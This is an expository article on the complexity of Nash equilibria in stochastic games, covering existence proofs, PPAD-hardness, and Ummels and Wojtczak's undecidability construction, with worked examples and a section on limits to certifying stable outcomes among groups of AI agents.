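# Computational limits on guaranteeing stable outcomes among interacting learning agents

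## Stochastic games, equilibrium and three kinds of guarantee

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents acting repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine each agent's payoff and, partly by chance, the situation they all face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), count it as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Computer scientists, who often call it a Markov game, use it to study learning programs that share an environment, such as traders in one market or cars on one road.

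A designer of learning agents may want to guarantee that they will settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no agent has reason to leave on its own. This guarantee depends on three separate questions: whether an equilibrium the designer would accept exists, whether anyone can compute it, and whether the agents will reach it if each one only adjusts its own behaviour to what it sees. A designer can easily answer the first question and take the other two for granted.

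### The model

The definition used by Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, is standard. A game has a finite set of states and a finite number of agents. In state $s$, agent $i$ has a finite set of actions. When the agents choose the joint action $a$ in state $s$, agent $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $q(s' \mid s,a)$. Play goes on for ever, so the model needs some way to add up an endless stream of payoffs. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies each payoff once for every step of delay:

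$$V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,u_i(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

One can read $\gamma$ as patience or as the probability that the game continues to the next step. Shapley had the second reading in mind. Vrieze (1987) recounts in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* that Shapley's original games stopped with positive probability at every step whatever the players did, and that discounted games are a special case of these.

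Some writers multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns the total into a kind of average payoff per step. Hansen and Nie do this, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does not. The scaling doesn't change which strategies are in equilibrium, but it does change the numerical size of an error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gain of 0.01 on the averaged scale is a gain of 0.1 in total. The numbers below are totals.

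In a small example game, two agents share a resource that is in a good state, G. Each chooses to restrain itself or to grab. The table shows what one agent receives.

| | The other restrains | The other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1, and G continues | 0, and G ends |
| **Grab** | 3, and G ends | 1, and G ends |

After any grab, the game moves to a dead state where both agents receive 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

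### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In general, the rule can depend on everything that has happened so far. Vrieze distinguishes two simpler types. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. In the example, "restrain for ten steps, then grab" is a Markov strategy, and "grab with probability 0.1 whenever the state is G" is a stationary one. Stationary strategies are appealing in practice because one list of probabilities per state describes them completely, whereas a rule that depends on the whole history may need unlimited memory.

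The idea of equilibrium goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, a 1950 note on one-round games. In both one-round and stochastic games, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Mutual restraint in the example gives each agent $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. An agent that grabs at any point gets a single payoff of 3 instead of the 10 that continued restraint would be worth from then on, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual grabbing is also an equilibrium, because when one agent grabs, the other gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by restraining.

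Restraint lasts only if the agents are patient enough. Restraining forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ to each agent, which is at least 3 exactly when $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. Below that, no schedule of threats and promises can sustain restraint. An agent that restrains now gets at best 1 immediately and 3 at the next step, and $1 + 3\gamma$ is then less than the 3 it would get by grabbing now. Even at $\gamma = 0.9$, restraint breaks down if the agents plan to end it at a fixed step. Suppose both plan to restrain for ten steps and grab on the eleventh. On the tenth step, an agent gets 1.9 by restraining and then sharing the final grab, but 3 by grabbing immediately, so it grabs early. The other agent can work this out too, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

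An approximate equilibrium relaxes the condition by letting an agent gain up to a small amount, $\varepsilon$, by changing alone. With $\gamma = 0.65$, mutual restraint is worth about 2.86 and a grab still yields 3, so restraint is not an equilibrium but is an approximate one for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.143. Whether that is good enough depends on how much effort it takes an agent to look for the better option.

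A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) relaxes the condition differently, by letting the agents coordinate through a shared signal, such as a public coin toss or a traffic light, that selects their joint action. It requires only that no agent would gain by rejecting the plan before seeing any signal and following its own strategy while the others keep to the plan. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) defines a Nash equilibrium as the special case of a CCE in which the agents randomise independently.

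Suppose that at each step in G a public signal is "both restrain" with probability 0.8 and "both grab" with probability 0.2. Each agent earns $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.8)$, about 3.57, if both follow the signal. An agent that rejects this plan faces a partner who still restrains with probability 0.8 at each step, and it cannot predict when. It then earns 2.86 by always restraining or 2.6 by grabbing at once. Both are less than 3.57, so the plan is a CCE. If the agents instead randomized independently with the same probabilities, they would not be in a Nash equilibrium, because each would do better by always restraining.

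### Why an equilibrium always exists

For two players whose payoffs always add up to zero, Shapley proved that both have optimal stationary strategies. His proof also gives an algorithm, which starts with a guess, for each state, of how much player 1 will collect from there on. At every state, the algorithm adds the discounted guess for the next state to the immediate payoffs, which gives a one-round zero-sum game that linear programming solves quickly. The value of that game becomes the state's new guess. As Garrido-Merchán explains, each iteration multiplies the distance between any two sets of guesses by at most $\gamma$. Such a map is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated iteration approaches that point from any start. In Garrido-Merchán's two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are about 4.74 and 5.26, and sixty iterations starting from zero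 come within 0.01 of both.

Eleven years later, Fink (1964) removed both restrictions in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proving that any finite discounted game, with any number of agents and any payoffs, has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in the same journal, gave a parallel proof.

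To prove that an equilibrium exists, Fink first fixes the strategies of all agents but one and asks how well that agent could do. The operator that defines this value is again a contraction, so the agent has a unique best value at every state and a set of replies that achieve it. Each strategy profile $x$ therefore has a set $\varphi(x)$ of profiles in which every agent replies optimally to what the others do in $x$. An equilibrium is a profile that lies in its own set of best replies. Fink then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which says that if a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a non-empty convex set of points of that region, and the sets do not jump abruptly as the point moves, then some point lies in its own set. He shows that $\varphi$ meets these conditions, so an equilibrium exists.

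This does not show where the equilibrium lies. Applying $\varphi$ repeatedly, the obvious way to look for it, can cycle forever. In the example, suppose agent 1 starts by grabbing and agent 2 by restraining. Each agent's best reply is to match what the other just did, so they swap roles at every step.

Copying Shapley's procedure does not work either. If the initial guess is that G is worth 0 to each agent, the only equilibrium of the one-round game at G is mutual grabbing, and the new guess is 1. With that guess mutual restraint pays 1.9, still less than 3, so the guess stays at 1. If the initial guess is 5, mutual restraint pays 5.5, and the guess climbs towards 10 provided the agents always pick the better equilibrium. A procedure with two fixed points cannot be a contraction. Something outside the mathematics also has to make the agents pick the same equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán writes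 that "existence is all that transfers" from zero-sum games to general ones.

### Three questions about one small game

Suppose the designer of the resource game wants each agent to end up with at least 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, some equilibrium achieves this, but with 0.6 the only equilibrium is mutual grabbing, which falls short. Fink's theorem applies in both cases because it guarantees only that an equilibrium exists, not that it is acceptable. For turn-based games in which each player simply wins or loses, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that an equilibrium always exists, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether there is one in which a chosen player wins with certainty.

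Finding the equilibria took a few lines of algebra here, but a game with fifty states and five agents can't be solved that way. The complexity classes below describe how hard it is to find equilibria in general.

Learning is where the little game turns awkward. Let $q$ be the probability, at each step, that the other agent grabs. Restraining for as long as G lasts is worth some amount $W$ that satisfies $W = (1-q)(1 + 0.9W)$, so

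$$W = \frac{1-q}{0.1 + 0.9q}.$$

Grabbing at once is worth $3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q$. Grabbing and restraint are worth the same at $q \approx 0.23$, and above that grabbing is worth more. Suppose two learners know nothing of each other and begin by trying both actions equally often, so each faces a partner with $q = 0.5$. Grabbing is then worth 2 and restraint about 0.91, so both learn to grab. Once both grab, neither gains by switching to restraint alone. This equilibrium is stable, but it is worth a tenth as much as the one in which both show restraint.

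The threshold of 0.23 is low because the agent faces the risk of a grab at every step. If the agent instead believes that the other has already decided either to grab at the start or to restrain forever, restraint is worth $10(1-q)$, and grabbing is better only when $q$ exceeds 0.875. This threshold is nearly four times as high, although the game and its payoffs are the same. What learners end up doing therefore depends on how they model each other, which the definition of the game does not specify.

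Learning agents can settle on a poor equilibrium even when their interests do not conflict. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents always receive the same payoff and three equilibria are worth 10, 6 and 4. If one agent picks among its three actions at random, the other's expected payoffs from aiming for these equilibria are −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33 respectively, because a failed attempt at either of the better two can give a payoff of −20. Independent learners that go by such averages settle on the equilibrium worth 4. According to Garrido-Merchán, independent learners that explore end up at the safer equilibrium under a wide range of conditions.

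### Checking a proposed equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium is easy to check, even though it may be hard to find. When all agents but one keep to the stationary strategies in a proposed profile, their random choices average out into fixed payoffs and transition probabilities. The remaining agent then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment, and linear programming can efficiently compute the best value it could obtain. The profile passes the check if, for every agent and in every state, this value exceeds what the agent gets under the profile by no more than $\varepsilon$. The check also covers deviations that depend on history because, as Daskalakis and colleagues note, some deterministic stationary strategy is always among the best replies to stationary opponents.

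If both agents grab with probability 0.1 at each step in G, each gets an expected payoff of $1.09/0.271$, or about 4.02. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that never grabs would get 4.74 against a partner that still grabs with probability 0.1, a gain of about 0.71. If both agents instead grab with probability of about 0.226, each is indifferent between restraining and grabbing, so neither can gain by deviating. This is the game's third stationary equilibrium, and it is worth about 2.55 to each agent.

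The check relies on the other agents keeping their strategies fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that simultaneous learning always violates this condition, because each agent's decision problem keeps changing while the others revise their strategies.

### Polynomial time, NP, PPAD and undecidability

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{30}$, or some forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. In a game, the input includes the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625.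 An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the table can therefore still be impractical when there are many agents.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is whether a large sudoku grid has a solution, since a correctly filled-in grid proves that it does and is quick to check. P versus NP is the open problem of whether every question whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The problem was still open at the end of November 2026, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) explained it for general readers and Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported on talk of secret breakthroughs.

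Fink proved that a discounted game always has a stationary equilibrium, so the computational problem is to find one. NP, a class of yes-or-no problems, does not fit this search very well. Computer scientists call it a total search problem because a solution always exists, and the relevant class is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

PPAD is defined by a single problem, End of the Line. The problem uses a network with one node for each string of $n$ bits, so $2^n$ nodes in all. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The node $00\ldots0$ has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other node where a line begins or ends. Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that such a node must exist because the line that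 starts at $00\ldots0$ has another end.

The puzzle is hard because the network is given only as two small circuits, one that computes the next node from any given node and one that computes the previous node. With a full map of the network as input, the problem would be trivial, as *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) observes. With only the circuits, one can follow the line from the start, but with $n = 100$ it may run through $10^{30}$ nodes. Any loose end counts as a solution, which leaves room for a cleverer method. Finding the end of that particular line is harder still, and *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) notes that an answer to this harder problem has no obvious short proof of correctness.

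This problem is relevant to equilibria because fixed-point theorems can be proved by walking along such a line. The proof divides the space of strategy profiles into tiny cells and moves from cell to cell by a fixed rule. The walk must stop, and there is an approximate fixed point near where it stops. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for stochastic games. It constructs a map whose approximate fixed points are approximate stationary equilibria, then reduces the search for such a point to End of the Line. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) also places the problem in PPAD. The problem is PPAD-hard as well, meaning at least as hard as everything in the class, because a stochastic game with one state and $\gamma = 0$ is a one-round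 game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game is already PPAD-hard.

These results are for approximate equilibria. The grabbing probability in the third equilibrium above is $(35 - \sqrt{721})/36$, which is irrational, so a computer that works with fractions can only approximate it. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) places the problem of finding exact stationary equilibria in games with any number of agents in a different class, FIXP.

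Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems are really hard. A proof that P equals NP would make them all easy, but a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that they are hard. Still, *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) treats PPAD-hardness as "strong evidence that a problem is intractable", which is the usual view. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) gives one argument for this view, which is that the two circuits can be arbitrary, and general circuits seem hard to analyse efficiently. Another argument comes from cryptography. Bitansky and colleagues showed in 2022 that PPAD is as hard as a pair of problems whose hardness cryptographers already rely on, and a 2026 paper derives hardness from a further such problem; *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites both. A fast general method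 for finding equilibria would therefore also solve problems that cryptographers assume are hard.

Undecidability is a different kind of obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Faster machines don't help, and the proof that this problem is undecidable relies on no unproved assumptions.

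### What a worst-case result asserts

All these results concern whole classes of games. If PPAD problems cannot all be solved in polynomial time, as is widely believed, then PPAD-hardness means that no single method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game of the class. It does not show how many of those games are hard, or whether the ones a designer cares about are among them. The resource game, for example, belongs to a PPAD-hard class but can be solved with school algebra.

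Undecidability likewise means that no single procedure can settle every case. Any one game still has a definite answer, and someone may well be able to prove it. Such theorems limit what a designer can promise about stability for arbitrary agents and environments. They may not apply if the promise covers only one game, or a narrow family of games with some helpful structure.

Equilibria that are hard to compute are also hard to learn quickly. If each step of a learning rule took polynomial time and the rule came close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of steps in every game, simulating it would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. This argument does not apply to rules that converge eventually but slowly. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if any rule with polynomial-time steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, however many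 steps it needs, then every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Learners can still miss an equilibrium that is easy to compute. In the resource game, both pure equilibria are easy to compute, but two learners that start by experimenting evenly miss the one worth 10.

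## Asking whether an equilibrium with a required outcome exists

Checking whether some equilibrium of the resource game gives each agent at least 5 took only a little algebra. This is a case of the constrained existence problem, which is to decide whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's payoff lies within given lower and upper bounds. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for all turn-based stochastic games, even when the only requirement is that one named player, player 0, wins with probability 1. This holds even if the games are limited to ten players.

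Such games always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises and every player needs only finite memory, but it may be a bad one. Ummels and Wojtczak noted in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), an earlier version of the same work, that a published algorithm for finding an equilibrium can return one in which every player is certain to lose, although the game has another in which every player is certain to win.

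### The games in question

A token moves along the arrows of a finite graph. Each vertex either belongs to one player, who picks the next vertex, or is random, with fixed probabilities for the next vertex. Some vertices end the game, and each of these has its own list of winners. A player's payoff is the probability of winning. There is no discounting, and a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

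Threats guarantee an equilibrium here. Each player starts with a strategy that secures the highest winning probability it could force if all the others combined against it. If one player deviates, the others combine against it, and its winning probability is then no higher than before.

Ummels and Wojtczak correct a slip in an earlier proof by requiring strategies to remain optimal even after other players have made mistakes. Suppose player 0 moves first and can end the game at once, which leaves player 1 with nothing. If player 0 moves on instead, player 0 wins anyway, and player 1 chooses whether to win as well. Player 1 cannot guarantee itself a win from the start, so even refusing to win counts as optimal for it, although no equilibrium contains that refusal.

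### From a computer program to a game

The undecidability proof starts from a primitive computer, the two-counter machine. It has a finite program and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. This is enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether such a machine will halt.

Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a ten-player game. The machine runs forever exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which player 0 is certain to win. An algorithm that decides whether such an equilibrium exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

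Each round of the game corresponds to one step of the machine. Player 0 supplies the counter values, and player 1 chooses the branch when the program tests for zero. The other eight players are monitors, four for each counter, and each can quit the game in every second round. If nobody quits, the game tests the first counter with probability 1/4, tests the second with probability 1/4, and otherwise moves on to the next round. A test always ends the game with a win for player 0.

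The graph is finite but the counters can grow without limit, so player 0's behaviour during a test encodes their values. Player 0 can go to a marked vertex or wait, and each wait has a 1/2 chance of ending the test. To encode a counter value of $i$, player 0 waits $i$ times before going to the marked vertex, and so reaches it with probability $c = 1/2^i$. A value of 0 gives $c = 1$, and a value of 3 gives $c = 1/8$.

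Player 0 wins every test even if it uses the wrong values, so the monitors have to give it a reason to use the right ones. Each counter has one pair of monitors, A and B, for the odd rounds and another for the even rounds. Exactly one monitor in the pair wins each test of their counter. The probability that the game ends in a test of that counter is $1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + \dots = 1/2$, so their chances of winning add up to 1/2. When their turn comes, A can quit for a payoff of 1/3 and B for 1/6, which also add up to 1/2. Both are therefore willing to stay only if A's chance of winning is exactly 1/3 and B's is exactly 1/6. If either quits, players 0 and 1 get nothing.

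What remains is to make these chances depend on whether player 0 updated the counter correctly. Let $c$ be the probability that represents the counter in the pair's own round, and $c'$ the one in the round after. Suppose the program adds one to the counter in between. A test of the counter happens in the first round with probability 1/4, and A wins it with probability $1 - c/4$. A test happens in the second round with probability 1/8, and A wins that one with probability $c'$. A's chance of winning within the two rounds is then

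$$\frac14\left(1-\frac{c}{4}\right)+\frac{c'}{8}=\frac14-\frac{c}{16}+\frac{c'}{8}.$$

With probability 1/4 the game lasts until the pair's next turn, when A's chance must again be 1/3. This adds 1/12. The total is 1/3 only if the expression above equals 1/4, which means $c' = c/2$. This is the required change, since adding one to the counter should halve $c$. The odds after the other instructions differ, so the balance requires $c' = 2c$ after a subtraction and $c' = c$ when the counter should stay the same.

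For example, let the counter be at 0, so that $c = 1$, and let the program add one. If player 0 leaves the counter unchanged, so that $c' = 1$, but makes no further mistakes, A's chance rises to 19/48 and B's falls to 5/48. B would get 8/48 by quitting, so it quits. If player 0 instead adds two, so that $c' = 1/4$, A's chance is 29/96, which is less than the 32/96 it gets by quitting, so A quits. A later error cannot cancel an earlier one, because the same pair checks again two rounds later.

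Player 1 must report the zero tests correctly for a similar reason. Treating a positive counter as zero requires $c$ to be 1 when it is less than 1, and treating a zero counter as positive requires $c$ to double from 1 to 2. In both cases the balance fails and a monitor quits. Player 1 can't randomise between the branches either. If both allowed player 0 to win with certainty, the "zero" branch would be worth at least 1/4 to player 1 and the other at most 1/6, so player 1 would always take the "zero" branch.

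If the machine runs forever, the players can simulate its computation correctly. No monitor then has a reason to quit, and with probability 1 a test eventually happens and player 0 wins. If the machine halts, a correct simulation has some chance of reaching a dead end where player 0 doesn't win, and an incorrect one makes a monitor quit. So no equilibrium has player 0 winning with probability 1.

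The proof shows a stronger result than undecidability, which is that any method that never wrongly certifies a game as having a good equilibrium will miss some game that has one. This is because the good equilibria correspond to programs that run forever. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no general method confirms that a program runs forever.

### A good equilibrium that needs infinite memory

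The same construction gives a game whose good equilibria cannot be played by any agent with finite memory. Ummels and Wojtczak take the machine that only adds one to its first counter, forever, and add an eleventh player, who moves first. This player can either leave, in which case it wins and everyone else loses, or start the game, in which case it wins whenever player 0 does.

The eleventh player starts the game only if starting it is also certain to end in a win. Player 0 must therefore win with certainty, which requires correct counting. In successive rounds $c$ must be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. An agent with finite memory can behave in only finitely many ways in a test, so it can produce only finitely many values of $c$. The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with certainty, but if all strategies have finite memory, no equilibrium gives player 0 any chance of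 winning.

### Which assumptions matter

The problem remains undecidable even if the players are forbidden to randomise. The 2009 version of the work proved undecidability only for this case and left the case with randomising players open. Without randomising, nine players are enough for undecidability, because one player can take over the roles of both player 0 and player 1.

The two cases can still have different answers for the same game. In one example, player 0 decides at the end whether player 1 or player 2 wins along with it, and each of them could have left earlier for a modest payoff. If player 0 tosses a coin, both are content to stay. If player 0 must choose without randomising, one of them knows it will lose and leaves.

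The question remains undecidable when players are limited to finite memory, as real agents are, if there are 14 players, or 13 if they can't randomise. "Yes" answers can be confirmed, though, by searching for a good equilibrium with one memory state, then two, then three, since each of these searches is a decidable problem. If a good equilibrium exists, the search eventually finds it, but if none exists, the search never ends. To prove undecidability, Ummels and Wojtczak reverse the roles of halting and running forever. They add a third counter that must go up at every step, with four more monitors to check it, so that an endless run requires infinite memory. They also change the dead end so that player 0 can win there. A good equilibrium with finite memory then exists exactly when the machine halts.

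*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies games without chance vertices in which payoffs are long-run averages. The constrained existence problem is still undecidable in these games if the players may randomise, even when they take turns and receive payoffs only at the end. If the players can't randomise either, the problem becomes decidable and is NP-complete. This fits the proof above, which stores counter values in probabilities and so needs some source of randomness.

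Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the ten-player game is certain to end whatever the players do, so the problem is undecidable even for games that are certain to end.

Less is known about games with discounted payoffs, such as the resource game, which the 2009 paper left open. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, shows that in discounted games without chance, a procedure can confirm every "no" answer. Deciding the question is at least as hard as the long-open problem of determining, given two numbers, a discount factor and a target, whether some infinite sequence of the two numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to the target. When chance is present, discounting seems unlikely to make the question much easier, because discounting can be read as a probability of stopping, and the ten-player game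 already stops with probability at least one half in every round.

The number of players may matter more. This proof uses ten, and nobody has shown that fewer would not be enough. In 2011 Ummels and Wojtczak thought it plausible that the two-player problem is decidable. A related question is whether a game with simultaneous moves and no discounting has any equilibrium at all. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) reports that this is undecidable even with three players if they can't observe each other's actions.

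### The same question in one-round games

In a one-round game, a proposed equilibrium is a finite list of probabilities, and the question is decidable but still hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove the hardness by turning logical formulas into two-player games. A formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem.

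Each player in the game chooses a literal, a variable, a clause or an opt-out. The table shows what a player receives for its choice.

| Own choice | Other chooses a literal | Other chooses a variable or clause | Other opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | 1, or −2 if the two contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| **Variable** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal belongs to it | −2 | −2 |
| **Clause** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal is in it | −2 | −2 |
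| **Opt out** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, and both players choose among its $n$ true literals with equal probability. Each gets a payoff of 1. Switching to a variable gives 2 in all but one of the $n$ cases and $2-n$ in the remaining one, which averages to 1. Switching to a clause gives at most 1 on average, because every clause contains at least one of the true literals. Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

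If the assignment leaves some clause unsatisfied, choosing that clause yields a payoff of 2 every time, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium. Similarly, the variables make it profitable to exploit a player who neglects one of them. Conitzer and Sandholm show that in the only other equilibrium, both players opt out and receive 0.

An algorithm that could tell whether the players can get 1 each in equilibrium, or only 0, would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. Telling whether the game has more than one equilibrium is just as hard, and counting the equilibria is as hard as counting the formula's solutions. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that deciding whether a two-player stochastic game has an equilibrium without randomising is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, a class that includes all of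 NP.

### When every player must win or lose with certainty

Ummels and Wojtczak found that the stochastic problem is decidable without any limit on the strategies when the required payoff for every player is exactly 0 or 1. For example, the designer might require that players 0, 1 and 2 win with certainty and that player 3 loses with certainty.

A player who is certain to win has no reason to deviate, and one who is certain to lose has a reason only if play reaches a vertex from which it could force some chance of winning against all the others combined. At any other vertex, the others can deter a losing player from deviating by threatening to join forces and keep it from winning. An equilibrium with the required payoffs therefore exists exactly when the players can together produce the required result without passing through a vertex from which a losing player could force a chance of winning.

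To decide whether such an equilibrium exists, an algorithm first finds, for each player who is supposed to lose, the vertices where that player could guarantee a positive probability of winning. It does this by solving a two-player zero-sum game. It then deletes those vertices, treats all the players as a single decision-maker, and checks whether the required result can be achieved with probability 1. This takes polynomial time for the games described here. For games with more complicated winning conditions, the problem can be NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, but it remains decidable. Whenever an equilibrium with the required payoffs exists, there is also one in which the players use finite memory and don't randomise.

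The undecidability proof requires player 0 to win with certainty but leaves the monitors' payoffs open. These turn out to be 1/3 and 1/6. The threat to quit can be used for measurement because quitting is so finely balanced against staying, and this balance is impossible if every payoff is fixed at 0 or 1. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009), in *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, likewise note that their undecidability proof depends on fractional payoffs.

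The decidable version covers the case that motivated the work, in which everyone is supposed to win. No player can then gain by deviating, so the question is only whether the players can bring about a win for all by acting together. With ten players, one can also check all 512 combinations of wins and losses in which player 0 wins. If none of them has an equilibrium, there may still be an equilibrium in which player 0 wins and some of the others win with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

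### Certifying a group of AI agents

A company might want a tool that reads a description of any group of AI agents and their environment and reports whether they have an equilibrium that meets the company's requirements. If the descriptions can express all the games above, no such tool can always be right. A tool that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid wrong answers, but it will sometimes fail to recognise an equilibrium that meets the requirements.

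The question may be much easier to answer for a particular group of agents. If someone proposes finite-memory strategies for them, a computer can treat each agent's memory as part of the state and check the strategies in the same way as stationary ones. A successful check proves that a good equilibrium exists, although it doesn't show that the agents would learn to play it. If the company searches every strategy with up to a thousand memory states and finds no good equilibrium, there might still be one that needs more memory.

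The proof also relies on agents that react to very small differences in payoff. If a counter stands at 10 and player 0 fails to add one when it should, the monitors' chances of winning shift by 1/16,384. The counter can't reach 10 before ten rounds have passed, and the game lasts that long with a probability of at most 1/1,024, so the monitor who quits gains at most about 0.00000006, measured from the start of the game. An approximate equilibrium with any realistic tolerance allows gains of that size. For games that are certain to end, Henzinger and Thejaswini give an algorithm that decides the approximate version of the question in exponential time.

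## The same question with limited memory, small tolerances or extreme attitudes to risk

The undecidability proof for the constrained existence problem assumes that agents have no fixed limit on memory, respond to even the smallest gain in expected payoff, and play without a fixed last step. Researchers have changed each of these assumptions, and most of the changes make the problem decidable. How useful the answers are then depends on how well the new assumption fits the agents.

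### A fixed amount of memory

A positional strategy prescribes one fixed move at each vertex, with no randomising and no memory. A game with 30 vertices and three moves at each has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of these strategies. The number of combinations is always finite, so the problem is decidable, and Ummels and Wojtczak show that it is NP-complete. A "yes" answer can be checked quickly from a list of the moves. The problem is NP-hard even with two players.

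If the agents may randomise, the list of moves becomes a list of probabilities, and there are infinitely many such lists. The question can still be written as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities, each agent's payoff from each vertex, and the most that agent could get from there by changing its strategy. The existential theory of the reals is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of this kind has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, credit Hansen and Sølvsten with a 2020 proof that the constrained existence problem for stationary strategies is complete for this class, which makes it as hard as solving any such system.

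Ummels and Wojtczak had already shown that an algorithm for the stationary problem could also compare sums of square roots. Given whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $k$, the task is to decide whether $\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_n}$ is at least $k$. The sum can be so close to $k$ that it is unclear how many digits are needed to decide. When they wrote in 2011, it had been an open question since the 1970s whether this problem is even in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes built on top of NP.

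They use a small game to produce the square roots. Players 1 and 2 take turns, and on its turn a player can leave for a payoff of 1/2, in which case player 0 loses. If the player stays, the game ends with probability $p$, and that player gets 1/2 and player 3 gets 1. Otherwise player 0 passes the turn to the other player with probability $x$, or else ends the game with a payoff of 1 for the player whose turn it was and nothing for player 3. Player 3 wants $x$ to be high, but players 1 and 2 stay only if staying is worth at least 1/2 to them. When $x$ is the same on both turns, this requires

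$$(1-p)x^2 - 2x + 1 \ge 0.$$

The largest probability that satisfies this is $x = 1/(1+\sqrt p)$, which gives player 3 a payoff of $\sqrt p$. With $p = 1/2$ this payoff is irrational, about 0.707, although every number in the description of the game is a fraction. To compare a sum of square roots with $k$, Ummels and Wojtczak combine one copy of the game for each root and let player 3 choose at the start between entering a random copy and taking a fixed payoff proportional to $k$. Player 0 can win with certainty only if player 3's expected payoff from entering is at least the fixed payoff.

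Giving each agent a fixed number of memory states does not change these upper bounds, because one can treat the memory as part of the state. The problem is still in NP if agents cannot randomise, and in PSPACE if they can.

A stationary equilibrium remains an equilibrium when an agent has more memory than the search allowed, because remembering the past doesn't help against stationary opponents. If the other agents use memory, the check has to include deviations that track the state of that memory. Suppose one agent alternates between left and right, and a second agent earns 1 whenever it makes the same choice. Without memory, the second agent matches half the time whatever it does, but with one bit of memory it matches every time. A check limited to memoryless deviations would wrongly pass the alternating strategy paired with a memoryless one.

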